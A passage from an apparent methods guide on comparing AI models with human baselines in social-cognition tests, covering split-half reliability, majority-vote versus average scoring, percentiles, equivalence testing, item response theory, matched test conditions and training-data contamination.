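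Human averages contain some chance variation, so even a perfect model wouldn't reach an R² of 1. To find a realistic maximum, the researchers used split-half reliability, which is how closely the answers of two random halves of the participants match. They split each experiment's participants 100 times and averaged the correlations.

Half a sample gives less precise averages than a whole one, so this correlation is too low. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects it:

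corrected correlation = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

If the two halves correlate at *r* = 0.80, the corrected value is 1.60 ÷ 1.80 = 0.89. Its square, 0.79, is the R² expected between the full sample and another sample of the same size from the same population. For CogGym's text experiments, this R² averaged 0.93. A model that predicted the true averages exactly could score slightly higher, about 0.96, because its predictions would have no sampling error.

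| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (R²) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human split-half reliability (R²) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random answers (R²) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result in all three columns. The gap for video is even larger on the subset of experiments for which the researchers could estimate human reliability. On that subset, Gemini's R² was 0.23 for video and stayed at 0.59 for text, where Grok 4.3 came first with 0.60.

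Wu and colleagues found that larger models matched people better, but that progress was much slower than on mathematics and coding tests. On text, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an R² of 0.51, no better than the 0.52 of its much older GPT-4o. They suggest progress is slower because companies can easily train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and few social judgements can be checked that way.

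The gap between models and people looks smaller when one compares distributions of answers. On text, the best models' distance from people's answers was 0.10, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the human participants and 0.28 for guessing. The best models were therefore about 78 per cent of the way from guessing to people by this measure, but only about 60 per cent by R². But for the distributions, the models estimated how a group of people would answer, while for R² they answered as participants themselves.

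The R² of 0.59 is lower than the norm study's, which was about 0.89, but an R² from one set of items can't be used to judge an R² from another. One difference is that the models in the norm study predicted averages. The scenarios there also ranged from drinking water to fighting, and variation is easier to explain when items differ that much. Many of CogGym's experiments change only a detail from one trial to the next.

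#### Bad data, or better models?

Poor original human data or badly copied experiments are unlikely to explain the low scores in general, because the 521 people in the replication matched the original averages much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Their R² of 0.84 is also a more realistic target than 0.93, because it includes differences between groups of participants recruited years apart. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini came closer to the original participants than the new ones did. In two video experiments, its R² was 0.21 or lower, while people's was 0.82 or higher.

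Wu and colleagues argue against the explanation that models differ from people because they reason better. Only 11 of the 258 experiments reported how accurate people were. In those, Gemini answered 73 per cent correctly and people 79 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini's answers also tended to resemble people's more in experiments where it did well relative to them (a correlation of 0.72). One would expect the opposite if better reasoning were causing the differences.

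This is a reasonable answer for those 11 experiments, but the sample is small, and the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.93. The researchers also deliberately chose experiments on which people do well, which leaves a model little room to do better. Most of the other experiments ask for judgements, such as how much blame someone deserves, and have no answer key against which a model could outscore people.

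In one example, a man called Fred tells a friend that his new laptop cost 51 dollars, and the story doesn't include the actual price. Participants gave only about a 19 per cent chance that he had paid exactly 51 dollars, and spread the rest over prices such as 50, 500 and 1,000 dollars. Gemini's answers matched a literal reading, giving 51 dollars a 100 per cent chance in every run, while people allowed for the possibility that Fred was speaking loosely or joking.

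## How does one calculate whether a model is above or below people?

A model that gets 78 per cent of a test's items right does better than people who average 70 per cent. But if five of those people voted on each item, their majority answers could easily score higher than the model's. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to compare the model with the average person, the majority vote or the best person in the sample.

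### The average person, the majority and the best person

Suppose that five people are each right 70 per cent of the time on items with a correct answer, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. The model's score of 78 per cent is eight points above the average person's but nearly six points below the majority's.

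Voting helps only if people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose instead that everyone answers the same half of the items correctly, but the other half are so misleading that only 40 per cent of people get each one right. The average person still scores 70 per cent. On the misleading items, a majority vote of five people is right only 32 per cent of the time, so the group scores (100 + 32) ÷ 2 = 66 per cent. A very large group would score about 50 per cent. Researchers therefore can't work out the majority's score from the average, and need people's answers to each item.

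The best person's score rises with the number of participants, even if all of them are equally able. If everyone has a 70 per cent chance of answering each of 20 items correctly, the best of five people will score about 82 per cent on average and the best of a hundred about 93 per cent.

The average person is a sensible comparison for a model that would replace a single adviser. The majority answer is a better comparison for a model that would replace a panel, such as three moderators who vote on whether to remove a post. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify summarizing human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

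### MoToMQA: 29,259 people and one answer per statement

A well-known claim that AI had reached adult level in theory of mind depends on a majority vote. The claim comes from *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test called MoToMQA (Multi-Order Theory of Mind Question & Answer). The researchers wrote seven short stories, each with 20 statements to judge true or false. Half test memory for facts, and half test theory of mind from the second to the sixth order, meaning two to six nested mental states.

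In April 2023 they collected 29,259 responses from people in the United Kingdom, each of whom read one story and judged one statement. GPT-4 did best of the five models they also tested, all of which are now obsolete.

People and models answered each statement under four conditions. For people, these varied whether the story stayed on the screen and whether the question put "true" or "false" first. Each statement got about 52 human answers per condition, but only one answer from each model. To compare the two, the researchers combined the human answers into one, which was "true" if more than half of the people said "true". On the 70 statements about mental states, which gave 280 answers over the four conditions, the human majority was right 90.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4 88.6 per cent.

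The 90.4 per cent is therefore the majority's score, in which a statement that 51 per cent of people judged correctly counts as much as one that everybody judged correctly. The average person's accuracy could be anywhere from about 45 per cent, if the majority was always narrow when right and unanimous when wrong, to about 95 per cent, if it was unanimous when right and narrow when wrong. It was probably below 90.4 per cent. If 40 per cent of people were right where the majority was wrong, individuals would have had to be right 96 per cent of the time on everything else to average 90.4. That seems unlikely, because the test had no attention checks and participants in the pilot study rushed so much that the researchers blocked the "next" button for a minute.

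GPT-4 may thus have done better than the average adult, and the paper's title may understate its overall result. But nobody can calculate what percentage of adults it outperformed, because each person judged only one statement and so has no individual score.

The claim about the sixth order is weaker. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, the researchers still write that GPT-4 "exceeds adult performance" there, with 93 per cent against 82, but they found no significant difference at that order. Each order has only 14 statements, so the 11-point gap amounts to one and a half statements. People and GPT-4 differed significantly only at the fifth order, where the human majority scored 98 per cent and GPT-4 82.

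Street and colleagues could have kept more of the human data by comparing the share of people who answered "true" with the probability that each model assigned to "true", as in distributional scoring. They already had these probabilities.

### At what percentile is a score of 80 per cent?

If every participant takes the whole test, researchers can calculate the percentage of people whom the model outperforms. Suppose people average 76 per cent with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a model scores 80 per cent. The model is (80 − 76) ÷ 12 = 0.33 standard deviations above the mean. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that many test scores roughly resemble, the model is near the 63rd percentile, meaning that it outscores about 63 per cent of people.

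On a short test, this percentile is biased towards the middle. People's scores differ partly through ability and partly through luck, and luck matters more when there are few items. On a 20-item test, the scores of someone who is right 76 per cent of the time in the long run have a variance of 0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 20 = 0.0091, or a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The variance of the observed scores is 0.12² = 0.0144. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves 0.0053, so people's long-run abilities have a standard deviation of 7.3 points. A model whose long-run score is 80 per cent is therefore 4 ÷ 7.3 = 0.55 standard deviations above the mean, near the 71st percentile.

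A longer test reduces the bias even without a correction. These are the results for the same people and the same model:

| Number of items | Standard deviation from luck | Standard deviation of people's scores | Model's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 points | 12.0 points | 63rd |
| 50 | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 66th |
| 200 | 3.0 points | 7.9 points | 69th |
| No limit | 0 | 7.3 points | 71st |

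The bias instead raises the percentile of a model below the human mean. A model that scores 72 per cent would be near the 37th percentile on the 20-item test but near the 29th after the correction.

The correction is approximate because it treats all items as equally hard. If some are easy and others hard, luck contributes less than the formula implies. Researchers can avoid this assumption by multiplying the observed standard deviation by the square root of the test's Spearman-Brown-corrected split-half reliability. With a reliability of 0.37, this also gives 12 × √0.37 = 7.3 points.

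The normal curve is an approximation too. With a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of 12, it implies that about 2 per cent of people score above 100 per cent. It also doesn't allow for ties, which are common on a 20-item test because scores move in steps of five percentage points. In this example, about 55 per cent of people would score below the model, 16 per cent would have the same score and 29 per cent would score higher. A developer could report either that the model outperforms 55 per cent of people or that it does at least as well as 71 per cent. With real data, it is better to count and report how many people score below, the same as and above the model.

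Both corrected and uncorrected percentiles are uncertain. With 40 participants, the small sample of people alone gives a 63rd percentile a margin of error of about 15 points. The model's score also depends on luck. If it got 80 per cent on 20 items, its long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 98 per cent, which covers nearly the whole range of human ability. With 200 items, the plausible range is about 74 to 86 per cent, or roughly the 42nd to the 90th percentile.

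### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

Asking a model the same 20 questions 50 times gives 1,000 answers. If 80 per cent are right and a researcher treats them as independent observations, the margin of error is about 2.5 points. But if the model gives the same answers every time, the researcher has only 20 independent answers, each counted 50 times, and the margin of error for a claim about questions of this kind is about 18 points.

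Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares it to an experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but only one participant. Repeated runs of a model all come from the same trained system, so they don't show how a population of test-takers would do.

Repeated runs are useful for the narrower purpose of estimating how often one model gives each answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that answers from separate, fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's range of answers. If a model answers the secret-loan item 1,000 times and chooses "manipulation" in 900, the researcher knows quite precisely how often that model chooses it with that wording and those settings. Averaging the runs for each item, as Wu and colleagues did with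 ten runs in CogGym, removes most of the random variation in the model's answers. Repetition can reduce this noise but doesn't create additional respondents (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*).

Testing several models adds respondents, but they aren't independent the way randomly chosen people are, as the correlated errors in the social-norm study illustrate. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) lists this lack of independence as a separate problem for anyone generalizing about all language models. Lin advises researchers who study a few models to limit their conclusions to those models and generalize over items instead, provided the items are a fair sample of the questions that matter.

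### Uncertainty from people, items and countries

A score can change if researchers choose different participants, scenarios or countries. Many benchmark designers ignore this variation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 16 per cent used any statistical test.

A mixed-effects regression estimates these kinds of uncertainty together. For each answer, it calculates

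log-odds of being right = average + AI difference + participant + item + country

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A 76 per cent chance gives log-odds of 1.15, and an 80 per cent chance gives 1.39. If an average person has a 76 per cent chance on an average item and the AI model has an 80 per cent chance, the "AI difference", which is zero for people's answers, is about 0.23.

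The last three terms are random effects. The regression treats the people, items and countries in the study as draws from larger groups and estimates how much the members of each group differ. Someone whose participant term is 0.5 has log-odds of 1.65 on an average item, or an 84 per cent chance. The same person's chance falls to 66 per cent on a hard item with a term of −1. For the AI model's answers, a run term replaces the participant term.

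| Random effect | The uncertainty it captures | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Other people from the same country might have scored differently | Test more people |
| Item | Other scenarios might have been easier or harder | Write more items |
| Country | People in other countries might have scored differently | Add countries |
| Run | The AI model might have answered differently another time | Repeat the test |

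No amount of one can replace another. A million runs, for example, won't show how the model would do on new scenarios.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a regression like this to compare AI and human reviews of scientific papers, with a random effect for the paper under review. Differences between papers accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation, so two comments on the same paper are not independent evidence about reviewers.

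Researchers who use a single difficulty term for each item are assuming that the item is as hard for the AI model as it is for people. To allow for differences, they should add a term for how much each item's difficulty differs between the model and people. Without this term, the margin of error for the gap between the model's and people's scores can be much too small. Researchers may also need a term for items that are unusually hard in one country, which is called differential item functioning.

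Two or three countries are too few for random effects, because they can't show how much countries in general vary. For models, Lin gives 20 or more as an example of enough for stable estimates. The bank with customers in Spain and Mexico can give each country its own fixed term, because the bank makes no claim about other countries. The regression doesn't weight countries by population, so researchers who want a figure for people in general have to apply the weights afterwards.

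#### Comparing item by item

A simpler calculation gives a good idea of how many items a comparison needs. For each item, researchers subtract the share of people who answered correctly from the share of the model's runs that were correct, then average the differences across items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends paired comparisons like this because variation that affects both sides cancels out.

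Suppose that a test has 100 items. From item to item, the model's score has a standard deviation of 40 points and people's has one of 20, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the differences is

√(40² + 20² − 2 × 0.5 × 40 × 20) = 34.6 points

Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6.8. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would have given a margin of 8.8.

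A four-point gap between the model and people is within the margin of error even with the better method. Distinguishing it from zero would take about 290 items. With 137 items, the number in *NICE*, the margin would be nearly six points. More participants would help little, because 200 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 12 points add a standard error of less than one point. Benchmark-makers who have money for either a thousand more participants or two hundred more scenarios would often do better to choose the scenarios.

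### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

The lack of a significant difference between a model and people doesn't show that the model is at human level, because a small study may fail to detect a large gap. For example, a study with 40 people and 20 items could miss a gap of ten points.

To show that two scores are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then have to show that the true difference is probably within it, usually with a method called "two one-sided tests". With a margin of five points, one test checks that the model isn't more than five points below people, and the other that it isn't more than five points above. The scores count as equivalent if both tests succeed. According to *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), at the usual 5 per cent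 significance level this is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the margin.

On MoToMQA, for example, Street and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the human majority and GPT-4 (p = 0.52). Their test result implies that the human majority alone was right in 22 of the 280 cases and GPT-4 alone in 17. The majority's lead is 1.8 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from about −1.9 to 5.5. Because the interval extends slightly past 5, the data don't establish equivalence within five points.

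Even that interval is too narrow, because the 280 cases are 70 statements, each tested under four conditions. If each statement had the same result in all four conditions, the interval would run from about −5.5 to 9.1 points, so GPT-4 could have been anywhere from a little better than the crowd to clearly worse.

A large test can also detect differences that are too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well AI models solve puzzles in English and in Korean, with an equivalence margin of ten points. Four of the 12 models in the equivalence test had a statistically significant difference between the languages, but it was at most 4.8 points, so all 12 met the standard for equivalence.

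#### Choosing the margin

The result depends on the margin, so researchers have to set it before they see the data. With a margin of ten points, GPT-4 would have counted as equivalent to the MoToMQA majority even on the cautious calculation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of five points in advance and also reports the results for three and seven, for readers who prefer a stricter or looser standard.

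Some researchers base the margin on how much scores usually vary. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a model can replace one of several human annotators, derives the margin from how much the annotators differ from each other. This is reasonable for labelling data, since researchers who already accept such differences between people can accept them in a model.

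A margin based on how much people vary is less suitable for safety. If a helpline's volunteers vary greatly in how well they recognize despair, a model could fall within that margin and still miss many more people than the average volunteer does. The margin should depend on the harm instead. Out of 1,000 people in despair, a margin of five percentage points allows the model to miss up to 50 more than the average volunteer does, and a margin of two points allows up to 20 more.

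When the human score is a minimum, the developer needs only the test that checks that the model isn't much worse than people, not both tests. There would be no reason to reject a helpline model for recognizing more people in despair than humans do, provided that it didn't also raise more false alarms.

A smaller margin requires a longer test. With the spreads in the 100-item example, the test would need at least 130 items for the 90 per cent interval to fit within five points, even if the model and people had the same average. For a margin of two points, it would need more than 800. Few social-cognition benchmarks with a human baseline could support such a claim.

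### One scale for people and models

A percentage of correct answers depends on the items. Someone who gets 60 per cent on a hard test may be as able as someone who gets 85 per cent on an easy one. Item response theory separates the two by estimating how able each test-taker is and how difficult each item is, and placing both on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

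1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

The number *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the item separates more able test-takers from less able ones. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, *a* is 1 for every item. Someone with an ability of 1 then has a 73 per cent chance of answering an item correctly if its difficulty is 0, 50 per cent if it is 1 and 12 per cent if it is 3.

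With a common scale, not everyone has to answer every item. Researchers could give each participant 20 of 200 scenarios, as long as the sets overlap, and still compare every participant with a model that answered all 200. But each item needs answers from many people, so one human attempt per task, as with Slater and colleagues' room-moving tasks, would not be enough.

The scale also allows a fairer comparison of mistakes. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares AI models with children, estimates each child's ability in this way, then compares a model's answers with those of children at about the same level. Otherwise, a model could seem unlike children only because it makes fewer mistakes than the average child.

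Ability differs from accuracy, though. *Position* (2025), a paper about what AI tests measure, warns that two models with the same number of right answers can receive different ability scores if the items they fail differ in discrimination.

#### When people and models find different items hard

A common scale assumes measurement invariance, meaning that each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for people and models. Lin requires evidence of this before anyone interprets a difference between their average scores. An item that is hard for people and easy for a model has no single place on the scale.

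Results from MoToMQA suggest that whether a model ranks above or below people can depend on which items are used. People got 98 per cent of the fifth-order statements right and 82 per cent of the sixth-order ones, while GPT-4 got 82 and 93 per cent. In log-odds, GPT-4 was about 2.5 below the human majority on the fifth order and about 1.1 above it on the sixth. A researcher would therefore rank GPT-4 well below people using only the fifth-order statements, but above them using only the sixth-order ones. Some of this reversal may be due to chance, since each order has only 14 statements, but no single ability score describes it.

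Most other evidence comes from school tests. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a study in which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a national test in Brazil. Models' answers also tend to vary less than people's, which compresses the estimated range of difficulty. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examines the grading of short written answers and finds that disagreement among human graders on a question does not reliably predict that models will grade it badly. Neither paper is about social judgement, but they are reason enough to check whether the same items are difficult for people and models instead of assuming so.

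A basic check is to estimate item difficulty separately for people and for models, then see how closely the two difficulty rankings agree. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) does this for exam questions by treating a group of models as students. The method needs many different models. Takayama and Shimizu warn that even tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates than a large sample of people, and repeated runs of one model don't solve the problem. When they applied item response theory to a well-known knowledge test, they also found that models' estimated abilities shifted systematically between two ways of running the test.

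Even if items were equally difficult for people and models, that would not prove that both use the same ability, since a model may only have learned to associate secret loans with fraud. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this the question of construct equivalence, or whether a psychological term means the same thing when researchers apply it to AI.

If the difficulties clearly don't match, researchers should report results for each type of item instead of using a single scale. For the bank, a model that recognizes requests for secrecy better than people do but misses flattery more often is not simply "at human level", even if the two differences cancel out in its total score.

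## What makes a comparison on the same scenarios misleading?

Suppose the bank gives the secret-loan item to 200 customers and to its model. The customers read an introduction, do two practice items, and then see the story on one screen and the options on the next. The model gets the story and the options in a single message, without practice. The scenario is the same, but the customers have to remember the story, and the model has no examples of what the researchers want. If the model scores ten points lower, it may be worse at recognizing manipulation, or it may only have lacked practice.

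### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the ability behind it. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student who knows the subject panics. Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in 1965, and Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines in 2020.

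Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the distinction between performance and competence to language models, which may not "know" anything in the human sense. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They object that researchers usually doubt that a model's high score shows competence, but readily accept that a low score shows a lack of it. Psychologists who study people and animals doubt both inferences. An animal that ignores a mark on its own face in a mirror, for example, may recognize itself but not care about the mark.

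A grammar test shows how much the conditions can matter. In the sentence "The letters that the neighbour who knows the teacher sent were lost", the verb has to agree with "letters", although two singular nouns stand between them. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. But the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

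That last finding supports the common objection that researchers sometimes hold models to standards that people would fail. A stricter standard can be reasonable for a model that will advise millions of customers, but it is then a safety requirement, and failing to meet it doesn't show that the model is worse than people.

Researchers need to match the conditions for people and models because otherwise they can't tell what caused a difference in scores. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, rejects the idea of fairness in such comparisons. She told IEEE Spectrum that the phrase "species-fair comparison" is "entirely inappropriate in reference to software". But researchers can match the conditions without believing that a model has a mind.

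### Six ways in which the tests can differ

#### Instructions and practice

Jones and colleagues used the same wording for people and models in their six theory-of-mind tasks. People saw an example passage with sample answers before the stories about white lies and sarcasm, and the models' prompts included the same example. The researchers also avoided adjusting the prompts to improve the models' scores.

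Researchers often pilot the human version of a test and rewrite whatever confused people, so a model given an unpiloted prompt is at a disadvantage. They can revise the model's prompt the same number of times, as long as they try the revisions on items that don't count towards the score. They should also report the result with the original prompt, because extra help can lower the score. *Perception First* (2026), which tests a model on what videos imply but don't show, reports that an added instruction about judging depth lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

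#### Time

People in online studies often want to finish quickly. Many models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and researchers or users can choose how much of this "thinking" to allow.

Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal calculation as many times as the researcher chooses. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks because something was too big. With few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. Testing it only at the lower setting would have made it seem unable to understand the sentence.

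More thinking doesn't always help. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures and videos at several thinking settings. On questions about what had happened before the scene shown, GPT-6 Astra scored 48 per cent at the medium setting, 64 at the next one up, then 50, and 56 at the maximum. The benchmark averages only 47 tasks per type, so a swing of 14 points is about seven tasks and may be partly luck. A researcher who tried every setting and reported only the best score would make any such luck look like skill.

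Researchers should decide in advance how much thinking the model can do, preferably the same amount as in the finished product, and record how long people take. If helpline volunteers have one minute to reply to a message, they should have one minute in the test, and the model should get no more thinking than it can finish in that minute.

#### Memory for the story

In the false-belief data that Jones and colleagues used, people read the passage on one page and completed its last sentence on the next, where they could no longer see the passage. The models had the whole passage available when they answered. Participants also had to say where the object was at the start and at the end, and the researchers excluded the 513 of 1,156 who got at least one of these answers wrong.

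Some of those 513 were surely careless, but others may have read the passage properly and forgotten a detail. Excluding them makes the comparison a fairer test of reasoning about beliefs, because everyone who remains knew the facts, but it also makes people look less forgetful than they are. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the story on the screen. They can also measure the effect of memory by removing the story for a random half of participants, as the MoToMQA study did in some of its conditions.

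In longer tasks, the model may forget earlier steps that a person would remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from unfamiliar puzzle games, not a social test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. People remember their earlier moves without a special set-up, so researchers who use a test with many turns need to describe what the model could retain between them.

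#### Tools

People can look again at any part of a photograph, but a model that receives it once and must answer immediately can't enlarge a corner to check who is holding the keys. When Guo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 inside Claude Code, a program that lets it carry out many steps on a computer, its score on 388 of their tasks rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41.2 to 57.7 per cent. For each model, a report could give either figure as "the model's score".

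Even the sheet of paper a puzzle is printed on can help people solve it. In one kind of puzzle, the test-taker sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that language models got worse at these puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models did badly without a program to help. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people must count too, but can look back at the scrambled alphabet as they count.

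Researchers should list the tools that the people and the model each had and, where possible, test the model with and without its tools. The bank's fraud staff should be compared with the complete product, because that is what its customers will use. Testing without tools is more useful for measuring what the underlying model can do.

#### Response format

In the false-belief test, people could type any word, while the researchers compared only the probabilities that the model assigned to the object's old and new locations. The model therefore could not give an irrelevant answer. Seventeen people did, and the researchers excluded them, which corrected for this difference.

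Asking a model a question can also give a different result from reading its probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on six models that are now obsolete. For example, after the words "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can check whether a model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", or ask it which word is most likely to come next. Reading the probabilities generally worked as well as asking, or better, and the two methods often disagreed. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

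For a safety test, the model's written answer usually matters more than the probabilities it assigns to the options. A man who asks about his online friend sees only the reply, so if it reassures him, a high probability on "manipulation" doesn't help him. Researchers should test the format that users will see, and try other formats before they conclude that the model lacks the ability. Many companies don't provide access to the probabilities, but researchers can still compare multiple-choice answers with free-text ones.

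#### What the question seems to ask for

People usually understand a test question as a request for their best guess, whereas a model's training may lead it to withhold judgement. This happened in a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, which had 1,907 participants and tested models that are now obsolete.

The researchers tested people, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 on five kinds of task: false beliefs, hints, irony, faux pas, and "strange stories" about lies, manipulation and misunderstandings. They ran the models in separate sessions so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They also wrote new items with the same logic but different content where the original items were public. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on everything except faux pas, the only task on which Llama 2 outscored people.

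In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without realizing it. The key question was a version of "Did Alice know that she was insulting Bob?", and the correct answer was always no. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't contain enough information to tell. When the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. They concluded that it could work out what the speaker knew but was "hyperconservative" about committing to an answer, perhaps because of OpenAI's measures to stop it from making things up.

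Llama 2 had the opposite problem. A test-taker who always answers no gets a perfect score on that question without understanding any of the stories, and follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2's high score was an artefact of this kind. GPT-4 scored low on the same task despite having the ability that Llama 2 lacked.

The original result still has some value despite the rewording, because a user who wants to know whether a colleague meant to insult him gets little help from a model that declines to say, whatever the reason. But the reason matters to a developer, since a clearer instruction may be enough for a model that is too cautious but not for one that can't follow the story.

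The wording "most likely" in the secret-loan item already calls for a best guess. If the model still chooses "cannot tell", researchers could ask it separately how probable each explanation is. They should also tell people and models the same thing about the purpose of the test. CogGym's standard prompt, for instance, tells the model that it is taking part in an experiment. The test should also include stories in which the speaker did know, so that always giving the same answer doesn't earn a high score.

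### What do failures on altered stories show?

Ullman altered false-belief stories in eight ways in 2023, including making the bag of popcorn transparent. In another alteration, the character can't read, so the false label on the bag can't mislead her. Ullman argued that GPT-3.5's failures on such stories should outweigh a high average score. If the model had worked out what the character could see and read, these changes would not have made it fail, so it had probably matched the story to a familiar pattern.

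Jones and colleagues object that Ullman tried the alterations on few items and on no people. Shapira and colleagues (2023) addressed the first point by testing 15 models on six tasks, and found that small changes of this kind could mislead all of the models. Ullman's results are therefore unlikely to be due to an unlucky choice of stories. But the larger study doesn't show how people would do, and familiar patterns mislead people too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

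Kosinski later made his test stricter by giving each task eight versions, including some in which the character knows the truth, and requiring a model to get all eight right. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds in past studies. But under this rule, someone who gets each version right 97 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would pass only about 78 per cent of the tasks (0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78). Unless the children were scored by the same rule, the comparison makes GPT-4 look worse than it was.

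Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a model can add if it uses a general method, even one unlike any that people use, but not if it has only stored the answers to a million sums, because it would fail on any sum it hasn't stored. By that standard, repeated failures after small changes to a scenario are evidence against competence, because a general method would still work after those changes. A single failure is weak evidence, since something unrelated in the new wording may have caused it.

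Researchers can strengthen the evidence by giving both the original and altered stories to people and models, then comparing how far their scores drop. Suppose people's scores fall from 97 to 94 per cent when the bag becomes transparent, and a model's falls from 95 to 60. The model's drop is 32 points larger, so it probably relied on something that people didn't. If people's scores fall from 97 to 65 instead, the altered story is harder or badly written.

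Researchers could alter the secret loan scenario so that the friend wants the man to discuss the loan with his daughter first. A model that still answers "manipulation" may have reacted only to the words "online friend" and "loan". But some careful people might still suspect fraud, and researchers would have to test people on the altered version too to find out how many do.

### Contamination

Old psychological tests are especially likely to be in a model's training data. Researchers have reprinted and discussed the false-belief task since 1983, usually together with the correct answer. Shapira raised this objection to Strachan and colleagues' study too, wondering whether the models had memorized the answers.

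New items with the same logic prevent a model from reciting an answer word for word. They don't remove the advantage of having read thousands of similar stories, but people who have taken many psychology tests have some of that advantage too. The new items may also be harder or easier than the old ones by accident. If a model scores 90 per cent on the old items and 80 on the new ones, memorization is a likely explanation unless people's scores fall by the same amount.

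Even a small leak can reverse a comparison. Suppose a test has 200 items, of which 40 were in the model's training data. If the model gets all 40 right and 75 per cent of the other 160, its total is (40 + 120) ÷ 200 = 80 per cent. People who average 78 per cent on the whole test would appear two points behind, although they are probably ahead on the items the model hasn't seen.

Jones and colleagues checked for contamination and found no sign that the existing tests they used were in the model's training data. Such checks give a model part of an item and test whether it can reproduce the rest, so they can miss a model that has learned the right answers without the exact wording.

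Researchers can also screen people for prior exposure to a test in a way they can't screen models. One of the tests asks about the feelings of the characters in Hemingway's short story *The End of Something*. The researchers excluded participants who said they had read the story before, which left 227 of 240. They couldn't rely on a model's answer to the same question, and a famous story is likely to be in its training data.

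Choosing test items by date can give better protection against overlap with training data. Hu and Levy used 222 sentences from news articles published in a single week in March 2023, after the models' training cutoff. For social scenarios, writing new items is usually more practical than finding recent ones. Guo and colleagues wrote new questions about pictures and videos from the public web. They acknowledge that the pictures may have been in the models' training data, though not together with the questions.

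#### Why a published baseline ages

A human baseline can become outdated. Once the items are public, they can enter the training data of later models, which may give those models an advantage that earlier ones lacked. People's answers can change too. After a year of news reports about online fraud, more people may recognize the secret loan as a trick, and opinions about what is rude or appropriate also shift. If a model from 2028 beats a human baseline from 2026, it has outscored people as they were in 2026, and it may have already seen the items.

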